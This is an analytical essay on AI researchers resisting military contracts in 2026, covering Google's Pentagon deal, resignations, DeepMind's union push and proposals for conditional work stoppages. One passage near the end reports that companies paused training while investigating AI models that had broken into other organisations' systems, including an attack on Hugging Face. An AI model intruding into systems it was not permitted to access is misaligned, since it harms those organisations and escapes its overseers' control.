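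The size of that group affected the employees' chances. In February, Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon with few good alternatives. By the end of April, if Google had refused, the Pentagon would have lost one of several suppliers, while Google would have risked the kind of punishment Anthropic received. Direct revenue was probably a minor consideration, since the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the leading AI developers were worth at most $200 million each.

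### The Pentagon's distrust of Google

Staff protest had some effect on the negotiations. On 18 March The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven after employees protested in 2018. Some feared that Google might sign a contract and then back out again. A former official said the court brief, which Google researchers had signed, had added to those doubts. Turner takes some credit for this hesitation because he recruited nearly half of the Google DeepMind signers.

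The officials spoke anonymously and may have had reasons to disparage a supplier during a negotiation. But if they described the Pentagon's mood correctly, a 2018 petition was still affecting Google's military business eight years later, long after the company had deleted the policy that the petitioners won. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February and Google two months later, a gap that the Pentagon's distrust may partly explain.

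It may also have made the final terms worse from the employees' point of view. A customer who expects a supplier's staff to rebel has good reason to deny the supplier any veto and to sign up several competitors as well. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single AI provider. Google had a commercial reason to show that its employees could not make it withdraw a second time. Nolan reported that management told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military and intends to continue.

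Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review is better evidence of restraint, since its proposal had been among the successful ones. Google withdrew on 11 February, only two days after Turner first wrote to Dean, so Turner's campaign cannot have caused the withdrawal. The reviewers apparently stopped a weapons project using authority the company had given them, much as Google's privacy team had done with Dragonfly.

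Reviewers could recognise the drone contest as weapons work because the Pentagon had described the product it wanted. The April contract lets the Pentagon start a new use of Gemini without submitting anything for Google to review, so the process that stopped the drone work has little to act on. Turner asks how Google can weigh benefits against harms, as its current principles require, when it does not know what the Pentagon is doing with Gemini.

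### Whether the contract broke the pledge

On a narrow reading, nobody at Google has broken the 2018 pledge. The signers promised to stay away from lethal autonomous weapons, and Google sold a general-purpose model under a contract stating that the model is not intended for them. The Pentagon says it does not want to develop weapons that work without human involvement. Even a DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that today's language models are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. There is no public evidence that Gemini has chosen a target without human control. On this reading, someone who improves Gemini supports autonomous weapons no more directly than someone who makes the Pentagon's laptops.

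Turner rejects this reading. He argues that Google is trying to build the best AI in the world and has agreed to supply it to a military that wants autonomous weapons, after signing away its ability to restrict how the military uses it. To show that the military wants them, he points out that in 2026 the Pentagon requested more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps. In his view, signers who cannot find out what their work is for are still responsible, because Google accepted that ignorance as a condition of the sale.

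The pledge's wording partly supports Turner. The signers promised not to "participate in" or "support" these weapons, and "support" presumably covers something less direct than building one. But if it covers everyone who contributes to a general technology that an army might use, many of the 5,200 signers were probably in breach when they signed, since academic researchers who publish better computer vision methods also make autonomous weapons easier to build.

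The clause on safety filters could produce a much clearer breach of the pledge. Suppose Gemini refuses to rank human targets for a drone that will attack without further approval, and the Pentagon asks Google to remove that refusal. An engineer who removes it has contributed to the weapon on almost any reading of the pledge, and a signer could decide in advance to decline the task. But if the request were classified, hardly anyone would know whether the signer had kept the promise.

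DeepMind's own promise is harder to judge, because Google signed the contract and DeepMind supplied the model. DeepMind does not appear to have withdrawn its signature from the pledge or explained how the contract fits with it. Musk is in a similar position. His company xAI accepted "all lawful purposes" terms before Google did, and he controlled xAI, so he could have refused them on his own.

### The signers who stayed

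Turner thinks signers at Google had three honest options after the deal: explain publicly why staying was consistent with the pledge, say they no longer held to it and why, or leave. He objects most to silence. When people sign such a promise and then stay without comment, he argues, governments and executives learn that AI researchers will not act even when someone crosses their clearest line, and "the next commitment they make is worth less." In the model of a resignation threat, this silence lowers management's estimate of the chance that any employee will leave, including those who never signed the 2018 pledge.

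Hassabis had defended working with the military in a 2025 interview with Time, before the April deal. He said that the world had become more dangerous, that the victory of democratic values was no longer certain, and that Google therefore needed to work with governments. He denied having compromised and said the company's principles had not changed, because they had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that a promise to weigh each case when it arises is not a commitment. He also notes that Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the revised principles, which omitted the explicit bans on weapons and surveillance. Turner is right on that point, because Google had replaced bans that applied whatever the benefits with a weighing of benefits against risks.

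Hassabis made a more general argument to Sebastian Mallaby, whose book about him, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in 2026. DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking a separate legal structure to protect their technology from Google's commercial interests, and Google refused. Hassabis came to believe that a governance board would probably fail in a crisis anyway, and that principles written years ahead would set the wrong limits. He decided instead to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be "at the table" when safety questions came up.

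People who stay can review contracts, as the drone case shows, and can slow or improve decisions in ways outsiders never see. Dean's signature on the court brief worried the Pentagon because he still worked at Google. A signer may also care more about how Google controls much more powerful AI in a few years than about one military contract, and may want to keep some influence over it.

Turner answers (and repeats in a shorter version for Transformer) that the April contract was as clear a test as Google's AI staff are likely to face, and that their influence did not produce "a single binding provision." He accepts that the senior people might have prevented something worse, but thinks the terms were close to the worst he could imagine. He also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his own proposal and that xAI would have supplied its AI regardless. At most, Dean or Hassabis could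 probably have made Google walk away. Turner thinks that if Google had shown independence earlier, it might have formed a common front with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Turner's evidence doesn't show what the executives did in private. He infers from the contract's weakness that Dean never threatened to leave. That is a reasonable guess, but Dean could have made the threat and failed, or argued hard without one. Turner's demand for a public explanation is easier to defend because it would not have required anyone to resign, though an executive who explained in public what the contract did and did not allow might have angered both Google and the Pentagon.

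Neither Hassabis nor Dean appears to have replied publicly to Turner's account, and Google has answered in general terms. In October a spokesperson told the BBC that the company follows "a consistent process" for public-sector contracts, including its AI principles, and has channels for employees to raise concerns safely. The statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), did not address the 2018 pledge.

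#### Dean's departure

On 5 August 2026, a few weeks after Turner published his essay, Dean left Google after 27 years. He was starting a company called Discovery Loop, in which Google would invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The same day, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

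Turner added a note saying that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that nothing public linked the departure to the Pentagon. Turner's reading is too generous to count as evidence, because Dean left more than three months after Google signed the contract, on good terms and with money from Google. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) listed employee protest among the pressures on Google at the time, along with delayed models and the loss of top researchers to competitors. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, likewise pointed to problems inside the laboratory that had little to do with the contract.

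The episode does support Turner's belief that a few people matter enormously to an AI company. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4 per cent that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Since the company is worth trillions of dollars, it lost more than $100 billion in value. Investors were reacting to several departures, to Hassabis's change of role and probably to what these changes implied about Google's position in AI, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to Dean. Even a small part of it would be many times the value of the Pentagon contract. If Dean had been willing to leave over the contract and had told Pichai so in March, the threat could have been worth taking seriously.

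### Resignations over the contract

Four people are publicly known to have resigned from Google wholly or partly because of its military work since the April deal.

| Person | Work at Google | Resignation | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner | AI safety research, DeepMind | By mid-July | The contract's lack of binding limits |
| René Mayrhofer | Android security | Announced in May, with notice until August | The contract, abandoned climate goals and secretive management |
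| Andreas Kirsch | AI research, DeepMind | Early October | Weak oversight of military AI and of future, more powerful systems |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineering, DeepMind | Week of 19 October | Work for the US and Israeli militaries, and the race to deploy AI |

The true number is higher. The BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were about to, and did not name them all. In July, Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal. In 2018 about a dozen people resigned over Maven, when Google had roughly half as many employees.

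In a farewell note dated 18 May, Mayrhofer, who describes himself as a pacifist, objected to the phrase "any lawful purpose," according to TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships*. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'* quotes him as writing that harming people was "not something that I can or will be involved with." He also seems to have refused specific work. AskFuzz's *Google director quits over military AI contract*, a less reliable source, reports that he said he would spend his notice period away from any AI system the deal might cover. That was probably easy to arrange for someone in Android security, and Google had little reason to fight a departing employee about it.

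Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on running electricity grids more efficiently. The day after the Pentagon contract became public, she stopped working and used sick leave and holiday. Biddle (2026) calls this a personal sick-out in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She resigned almost six months later, and spoke to the press despite a contract that she said forbade her to criticise Google. Kirsch told Business Insider in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, but did not leave until October.

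None of the four is known to have given the 2018 pledge as a reason for leaving. Turner cited it when arguing about other people's duties, but said he left because he could not make himself do any more work after Google signed. He had been thinking about leaving since February and believes he would have stayed a few months longer without the deal. Since the pledge did not require its signers to resign, these departures are better evidence of personal conviction than of the pledge's influence.

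No change to the contract is known to have followed. One reason is timing. The Maven resignations came while Google was still deciding whether to renew that contract, so executives could reduce the damage by letting it lapse. The known resignations in 2026 all came after the signing, one at a time over about five months, and Google could not have kept any of these people without breaking or renegotiating its new agreement with the Pentagon. Many employees also did not know there was anything to protest. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google had never clearly announced the deal to its staff, and that some had not heard of the letter to Pichai, which had around 1,000 signatures by early May.

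The people who left also risked less than most would have. Mayrhofer is a tenured professor and pointed out that many of his colleagues did not have that security. Turner had no new job when he published his account, but he had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. A DeepMind employee who stayed told the BBC that many of those who had joined for the lab's original mission might leave, but that people at the start of their careers could replace them.

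## The DeepMind union's demand for a right to refuse

In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two trade unions. Their demands included a right for every employee to decline projects on moral grounds. Employees who sign a refusal pledge can still be dismissed for keeping it, but a right written into an agreement would put a duty on Google. By early December the staff were still waiting for a ballot. Even if they win the ballot, British law will not oblige Google to negotiate over moral objections.

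### The demands

The campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped the weapons and surveillance clauses from its AI Principles. That April the Financial Times reported that about 300 London staff had sought to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). Google's Pentagon contract gave them another grievance, and on 5 May 2026, eight days after Google signed it, the CWU and Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, wrote to management. The main demands, as Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reported them, were:

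- "the individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds";
- an independent ethics oversight body;
- the return of Google's commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools;
- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military.

Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* lists stronger protection for whistleblowers among the union's demands. A DeepMind employee, writing in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, also wanted assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

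The right to refuse would protect employees who use it, but Google could still reassign the work to others. With that protection, more people would probably refuse, and a project that needed a rare skill could run short of staff. Employees who signed the 2018 autonomous weapons pledge could also keep that promise without resigning.

The ethics body could constrain Google more, provided its decisions were binding. Google's existing internal review led the company to withdraw from a Pentagon drone contest. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan (*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026) that a seat in such reviews, or even on the board of Google's parent company, could restore the leverage that staff had lost since 2018.

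### From the April vote to the November application

Of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted, 98 per cent supported seeking recognition. Most accounts place the vote in April, but the union's own statement, Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), dates it to May. The statement doesn't include the number of voters, so it is unclear how many people the 98 per cent represents. Employees outside the union had no vote, and the organisers still have to persuade them.

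The unions gave Google ten working days to reply. On 19 May it declined to recognise them but offered to meet through Acas, Britain's publicly funded conciliation service. A spokesperson called this "a standard next step" (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*).

*Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (Khalili, 2026) reports that DeepMind sent human resources staff but no senior executives to the first meeting, on 1 July, which John Chadfield of the CWU called "a time-wasting exercise." An employee read out a letter accusing Google of shutting down internal chat channels and reprimanding people who got round the restrictions. DeepMind denied that talks had stalled and said the two sides had agreed how to define the group of workers the unions wanted to represent.

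On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. Google DeepMind replied that it had "acted in good faith from the outset," according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). On 1 December Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that staff would vote "soon" but gave no date. The CAC does not appear to have published a decision.

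Accounts also differ on how many people the unions would represent. Bot Mutiny, summarising a Wired report, gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 employees in London. The larger figure may describe the whole office and the smaller one the group named in the application. The difference will matter in the ballot because only people in the agreed group, legally called the bargaining unit, can vote.

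### How recognition works in Britain

The unions applied at a good time because the government removed two of the hardest tests on 6 April 2026 (CAC, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, 2026). The table shows the effect on a bargaining unit of 1,000 people.

| Stage | Before 6 April 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| CAC accepts the application | 100 union members, and evidence that most of the unit would probably support recognition | 100 union members |
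| Recognition without a ballot | 501 union members, normally | 501 union members, normally |
| Recognition after a ballot | More votes for than against, and at least 400 in favour | More votes for than against |

The organisers told Steinhorn they hope more than half of the 1,200 people in the office will vote. If 601 voted and 301 of them voted yes, the unions would win. Under the old rules, they would have needed 480 yes votes. If the unions lose, they cannot apply again for the same group for three years.

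The CAC's guide, *Statutory Recognition*, sets time limits for each stage. The committee has ten working days to accept an application, then 20 to help the two sides agree on the bargaining unit, and ten more to settle it if they cannot. It must wait another ten before arranging a ballot, which should take place within 20 working days after it appoints someone to run it. If every stage took the full time allowed, DeepMind's staff would vote in late February 2027. The committee can extend most of these limits, and an early agreement on the unit would bring the vote forward.

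Disagreements about who belongs in a bargaining unit are common. Workers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, are organising in the same CWU branch as DeepMind's staff. They needed a CAC hearing in October to settle who would be in their unit, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

A rival union could also complicate the DeepMind application. On 2 November, three days after a new law gave unions a right of access, Google agreed to let Prospect, which represents many engineers and scientists, recruit in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect also hopes to win recognition. The CAC must reject an application if another union already has a bargaining agreement covering any worker in the unit. Google could therefore shut out the CWU and Unite by voluntarily recognising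 Prospect for its London staff before the CAC accepts the DeepMind application. There is no sign that Google plans to do this.

### What Google would have to negotiate

According to Steinhorn, DeepMind argues that staff may legally negotiate over pay, hours and holidays but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. This is correct about what Google can be forced to discuss. For the purposes of compulsory recognition, Schedule A1 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines collective bargaining as "negotiations relating to pay, hours and holidays." Another part of the Act has a wider definition that includes the allocation of work and the duties of employment. A right to refuse would fit easily within that wider definition, but Parliament expressly excluded the definition from compulsory recognition.

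Judges have read "pay, hours and holidays" generously. In *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that nearly all of the pilots' proposals on rosters were open to bargaining, although the airline had refused to discuss most of them. But rosters have an obvious connection with hours and holidays because they determine when pilots work, while an objection to military work concerns the purpose of the work.

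The unions might do better with a narrower proposal, such as a rule that nobody loses salary or a bonus for declining a project on moral grounds. This would be about pay in the ordinary sense of the word, though Google could argue that it is really about how work is allocated. The courts do not seem to have decided the question.

The same schedule lets an employer and a union add any subject they both accept, before or after recognition, so DeepMind's argument would be wrong if it meant that the law forbids wider talks. Google is free to bargain over a right to refuse, and declining would be its choice. The unions have not always sought wider talks. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, an undated petition for staff across Google's British operations, seeks bargaining only over "Pay, Hours & Holidays".

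Recognition obliges an employer to negotiate but not to agree. If the two sides cannot settle on a procedure for their talks, the CAC can impose one that a court will enforce, but neither the CAC nor the court can set the terms of the agreement. Because DeepMind's researchers are well paid, the unions' best chance of winning a conscience clause is probably to offer to accept a smaller pay rise in return.

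Such a clause would need careful drafting because British law presumes that a collective agreement is not itself a binding contract. Its terms can become binding when they form part of each worker's own contract, but judges do not always allow this. In *Malone v British Airways* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that the airline's agreement with its unions on minimum cabin crew numbers was "binding only in honour," because otherwise a few crew members could have stopped a flight. Google could similarly argue that a few engineers should not be able to stop a product launch. To avoid that argument, the agreement should say plainly that each employee can enforce the right to refuse.

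### Research strikes

DeepMind staff are also considering "research strikes," in which they would hold back work likely to greatly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. None appears to have taken place. Sofia Liguori, one of the researchers who resigned in October, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes," but said staff were not close to one.

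A researcher who resigns can put pressure on Google only once, and the union loses a member, whereas a researcher on strike stays at the company, can strike again later and leaves no vacancy to fill. To use invented figures, if 200 researchers whose work is worth $25,000 a week each stopped improving Gemini for four weeks, Google would lose $20 million, the same as from ten resignations at $2 million each. It would lose less if the strikers caught up afterwards or if colleagues in California covered for them. Google might not even notice a small strike, because good researchers often go weeks without a useful result.

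DeepMind worries a lot about losing staff, according to Steinhorn's sources, and new recruits struggle to keep up with the fast-changing technology. But some employees want to organise quickly because they expect companies to argue soon that automation can replace researchers too.

#### When a strike is lawful

A British union does not need recognition to call a strike. It does need to meet several conditions, or the employer can ask a court to stop the action:

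- The dispute must be between workers and their own employer. It must be wholly or mainly about matters such as terms and conditions, the allocation of work, discipline or union recognition.
- A majority of those voting in a secret ballot must support the action. The ballot paper asks separately about a strike and about lesser action, such as refusing certain tasks.
- At least half of the members entitled to vote must take part, a rule that the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for abolishing.
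- The union must give the employer ten days' notice before the action starts.

If the union meets these conditions, dismissing employees for taking part counts as unfair dismissal. Employees who stop work without their union's backing usually lack this protection, so an informal research strike would be risky.

The condition about the subject of the dispute is the hardest for DeepMind's staff to meet. In 1977 BBC technicians threatened to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled in *BBC v Hearn* that this was a political protest and not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have been a trade dispute if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. The DeepMind unions' demand for a right to refuse is of this kind, but their demand for an end to military use looks much more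 like the technicians' protest.

Later judgments support both sides. In *Universe Tankships* (1982) Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute just by demanding a contract term about it. But in *P v NASUWT* (2003) the House of Lords accepted that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil had a trade dispute, because they disagreed with the school about what their jobs required. A strike for a right to refuse would therefore have a reasonable chance of being lawful, although Google could cite statements by the campaign as evidence that it mainly aims to end the military contracts.

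Participants in a research strike could also lose more pay than they expect, because DeepMind could warn them that it will not accept partial work. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a council had given this warning to an officer who spent several weeks doing all his work except answering councillors' enquiries. Answering them would have taken only a few hours, but the Court of Appeal held that the council owed him nothing for the whole period.

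### The lifelong non-disparagement clause

When Liguori left, she disclosed that DeepMind's employment contract for researchers contains a lifelong non-disparagement clause. She told Steinhorn that she had found nothing as restrictive at any other leading AI lab.

DeepMind's clause is part of the job contract, unlike the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements, so researchers accept it before they know what they might want to criticise. British law cancels any contract term that stops a worker from making a legally protected whistleblowing disclosure, but this protection would not cover a worker who simply thinks a lawful military contract is wrong.

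Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is looking to amend the clause in existing contracts because of Liguori's campaign. Employees also told Steinhorn that the bad publicity had made managers more cautious with the union. If the company makes the change, one person's resignation will have achieved something that more than six months of recognition efforts had not, though it would be a minor concession for Google.

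### Conscience clauses in other professions

No union agreement at a technology company is well known for giving staff a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Journalism and medicine have closer precedents, though several come from legislation rather than union agreements.

Many American and Canadian newspaper unions have won a clause that lets reporters keep their names off an article. In December 2001, reporters at the Montreal Gazette withheld their bylines because the owner, CanWest, was making its newspapers print editorials written at head office. The paper still published their articles, and managers warned staff against criticising the policy in public. A byline clause protects reporters' reputations but gives them no control over what the paper prints.

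Since 1935, French journalists who leave because their publication has been sold, or has sharply changed its editorial line, can claim severance pay as if they had been dismissed. This makes a threat to resign more credible, but it can also help an owner replace critics. In 2023, journalists at the Journal du Dimanche went on strike for 40 days against a new editor who came from a far-right magazine, but he took the job and most of them left.

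Hospital unions in California have negotiated a weaker procedure called "assignment despite objection." A nurse who considers an assignment unsafe does the work but files a form saying so, and a committee of nurses can take up the complaint with management. DeepMind's unions could ask for something similar if Google rejects a right to refuse. The forms would at least record which projects worried the people working on them.

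British doctors and nurses have a legal right to refuse under the Abortion Act 1967, which says that nobody with a conscientious objection has to "participate" in an abortion. Two senior midwives in Glasgow argued that this also excused them from supervising the staff who did. In *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the right covers only hands-on involvement. DeepMind's staff would face the same difficulty in defining whom a right to refuse covers. A clause limited to engineers who adapt Gemini for weapons would protect very few people in London, but Google would almost certainly reject one that covered everyone who works on Gemini.

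British engineers have successfully refused work without a contractual right to do so at least once. In 1974, workers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to service jet engines belonging to the Chilean air force, which had bombed the presidential palace during the 1973 coup. Their union representatives supported them, and their colleagues would not take over the job. The engines sat in crates outside the factory until 1978, when somebody removed them during the night.

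## Conditional pledges to stop work on advanced AI

The Rolls-Royce workers kept the Chilean engines grounded because nobody else in the factory would take over the job. An AI researcher who stops work also has to worry about competitors, some only months behind. In May 2026, the LessWrong forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a way for researchers at competing companies to stop together. There is no public sign that anyone has tried it. AI company staff have so far signed a petition, resigned one at a time and criticised their employers in public, while AI has taken over a growing share of their work.

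### The proposal

Each signer would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months, but only if at least N employees at every leading developer made the same promise. The proposer left both numbers open and suggested seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. The idea came partly from biologists' decision to stop working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

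The plan starts with a survey asking employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what prevents them. Even if no pledge followed, safety organisations would learn which obstacles to work on. A university or similar partner would have to review the survey's ethics, because people could lose their jobs for answering honestly.

If enough people were interested, organisers would build a website to collect signatures. They would verify where each signer worked, keep the names secret and publish a running total for each company under a label such as "Org. A." Signers could see how close the pledge was to being triggered and prepare for it. The proposer thinks the totals would impress governments more than another open letter, even if the pledge were never triggered, because signers would be offering to give something up.

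Once every company reached N, the website would publish the names and the signers would stop work. The halt would give safety researchers and governments a few extra months. If governments did not use that time to act, the signers would return to the same race.

The proposer argues that even a failed pledge would strengthen the case for regulation by showing that researchers are reluctant to restrain the industry themselves. That seems too convenient, because a politician who opposes regulation could cite the low number of signatures as evidence that the people who know AI best are not very worried about it, which is the impression the proposer wanted to correct.

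### Why the condition helps

A researcher who stops work alone risks their career and barely slows AI development. Companies have a similar problem. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, and tens of thousands of people signed it. According to Lawfare, no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. People who sign a conditional pledge give up very little until its trigger condition is met, so nobody has to stop first.

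A conditional pledge works for people who would rather stop than continue if enough others stop too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. But some researchers might prefer to keep working while everyone else stops, since they could then make the next big discovery. If most people think like that, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and signers would break their promise once the pledge took effect unless somebody could punish them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma too.

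The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that a small change in one person's threshold for acting can change what a whole group does. Suppose ten researchers each have a threshold, the number of colleagues who must already have stopped work before they will stop too. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The researcher with a threshold of 0 stops, which is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have stopped. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first researcher would still stop, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people.

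| | Thresholds | Researchers who stop |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| One threshold raised | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| One threshold raised, with a pledge that takes effect at six signatures | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

The two groups hold almost identical views, so an observer who saw only one person stop could badly underestimate how many others were willing. A conditional pledge can get those others to stop too. Six people in the altered group have thresholds of 5 or less, so each would stop if five others did. They all sign, the pledge takes effect, and the remaining four join one after another.

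Organisers have to choose the required number of signatures carefully. A pledge that took effect at two signatures would fail in the altered group, because only one person would stop if just one other did, while a pledge that needed all ten would fail if even one researcher was determined to carry on.

The real proposal is harder to trigger because it needs N signers at each of seven companies. If each company independently had an 80 per cent chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven reaching it would be only about 21 per cent. Success at one company would probably encourage staff elsewhere, which would improve the odds, but a single company where few people care could still keep the pledge from taking effect.

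### Problems in practice

Organisers need proof that signers work where they say they do, but if they check by emailing a work address, the employer may be able to see the message. The proposer doubts that a work address can be checked without any risk. Signers would also have to trust totals they could not verify. A manager could sign to find out how the system worked, or a few false signatures could set off a stoppage that was smaller than it looked.

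#### Jobs, visas and pay

A US employer could probably dismiss the signers lawfully, because they would be protesting what the company builds rather than their own pay or working conditions. Many of them are also immigrants. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents. Someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, but a stoppage might last six months.

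A strike fund could replace some of the lost pay. If 1,000 signers each needed $250,000 a year, six months would cost $125 million, over 600 times the fund that Google employees raised in 2018. The fund would not replace shares that dismissed signers had not yet fully earned. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* struggled to imagine a large fraction of staff giving up unvested stock, and someone else replied that people who resign lose their bargaining power. Signers who stop work temporarily keep that power only if the company takes them back.

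#### Signers who carry on working

Publishing the names after the trigger would put some pressure on signers to keep their word, but it may not be enough. Members of the Free State Project, a libertarian movement, promised to move to New Hampshire within five years once 20,000 people had signed. The project reached 20,000 signers in February 2016. By its own count, about 6,200 people had moved by 2022, nearly 2,000 of them before the trigger. Moving to another state is a bigger upheaval than taking six months off, but AI workers may be offered millions of dollars to stay on the job, and the Free Staters had no such incentive to stay at home.

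AI companies would have a strong incentive to make such offers, and the first company to get its researchers back would gain the most. Signers also could not easily check on each other. Someone who goes to the office and promises to do only safety research might be improving the next model without signers at other companies knowing.

#### China and the companies close behind

Employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek could face government scrutiny as well as dismissal, so the proposer asks whether the pledge would be worth having without them. Leaving them out would make the pledge easier to trigger but might put off American researchers. It would also strengthen the objection that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

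A commenter on the proposal estimated that the developers they trusted least, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, were two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI. If the leaders stopped for six months while a rival three months behind continued at the leaders' old pace, the rival would catch up halfway through and end the pause three months ahead. A two-month pause would avoid that, but it would give governments hardly any time to act.

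The same commenter wanted signers to commit explicitly to safety work, and raised the worse possibility that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposer agreed that the second tier was close behind, but said the plan already included Meta and xAI. They thought most people still believed that the companies needed their researchers and that a walkout would slow them down, but conceded that "the window for researchers to have a major impact may be closing."

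### What AI company staff have done

#### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The government could fully grant this request without slowing AI development, although ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the petition as a request to slow it.

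The petition had 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of whom kept their names off the public list, according to akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reprints a breakdown from the first evening in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
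| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals come from LinkedIn, and Google's seems to cover only DeepMind. If the petition had been a conditional pledge with N set at 200, Google would have been one signature short that evening. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, would have been much further short, since Mowshowitz noticed that its staff were conspicuously absent.

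Most signers took little risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the petition, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. The petition is therefore weak evidence of how many people would defy their managers. It may still have made later action easier. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another developer, said it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. In Granovetter's model, people cannot act on their thresholds unless they know what others are doing.

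Both companies paused some of their training that summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, attributes this partly to the petition. But the companies were also investigating models that had broken into other organisations' systems, and Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI's pause. That pause was brief, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which it released the following week.

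#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked previously, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions." The post had 169 million views within five days, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

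Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. Anthropic probably lost little work when he resigned, but the embarrassment was much greater because senior colleagues backed him.

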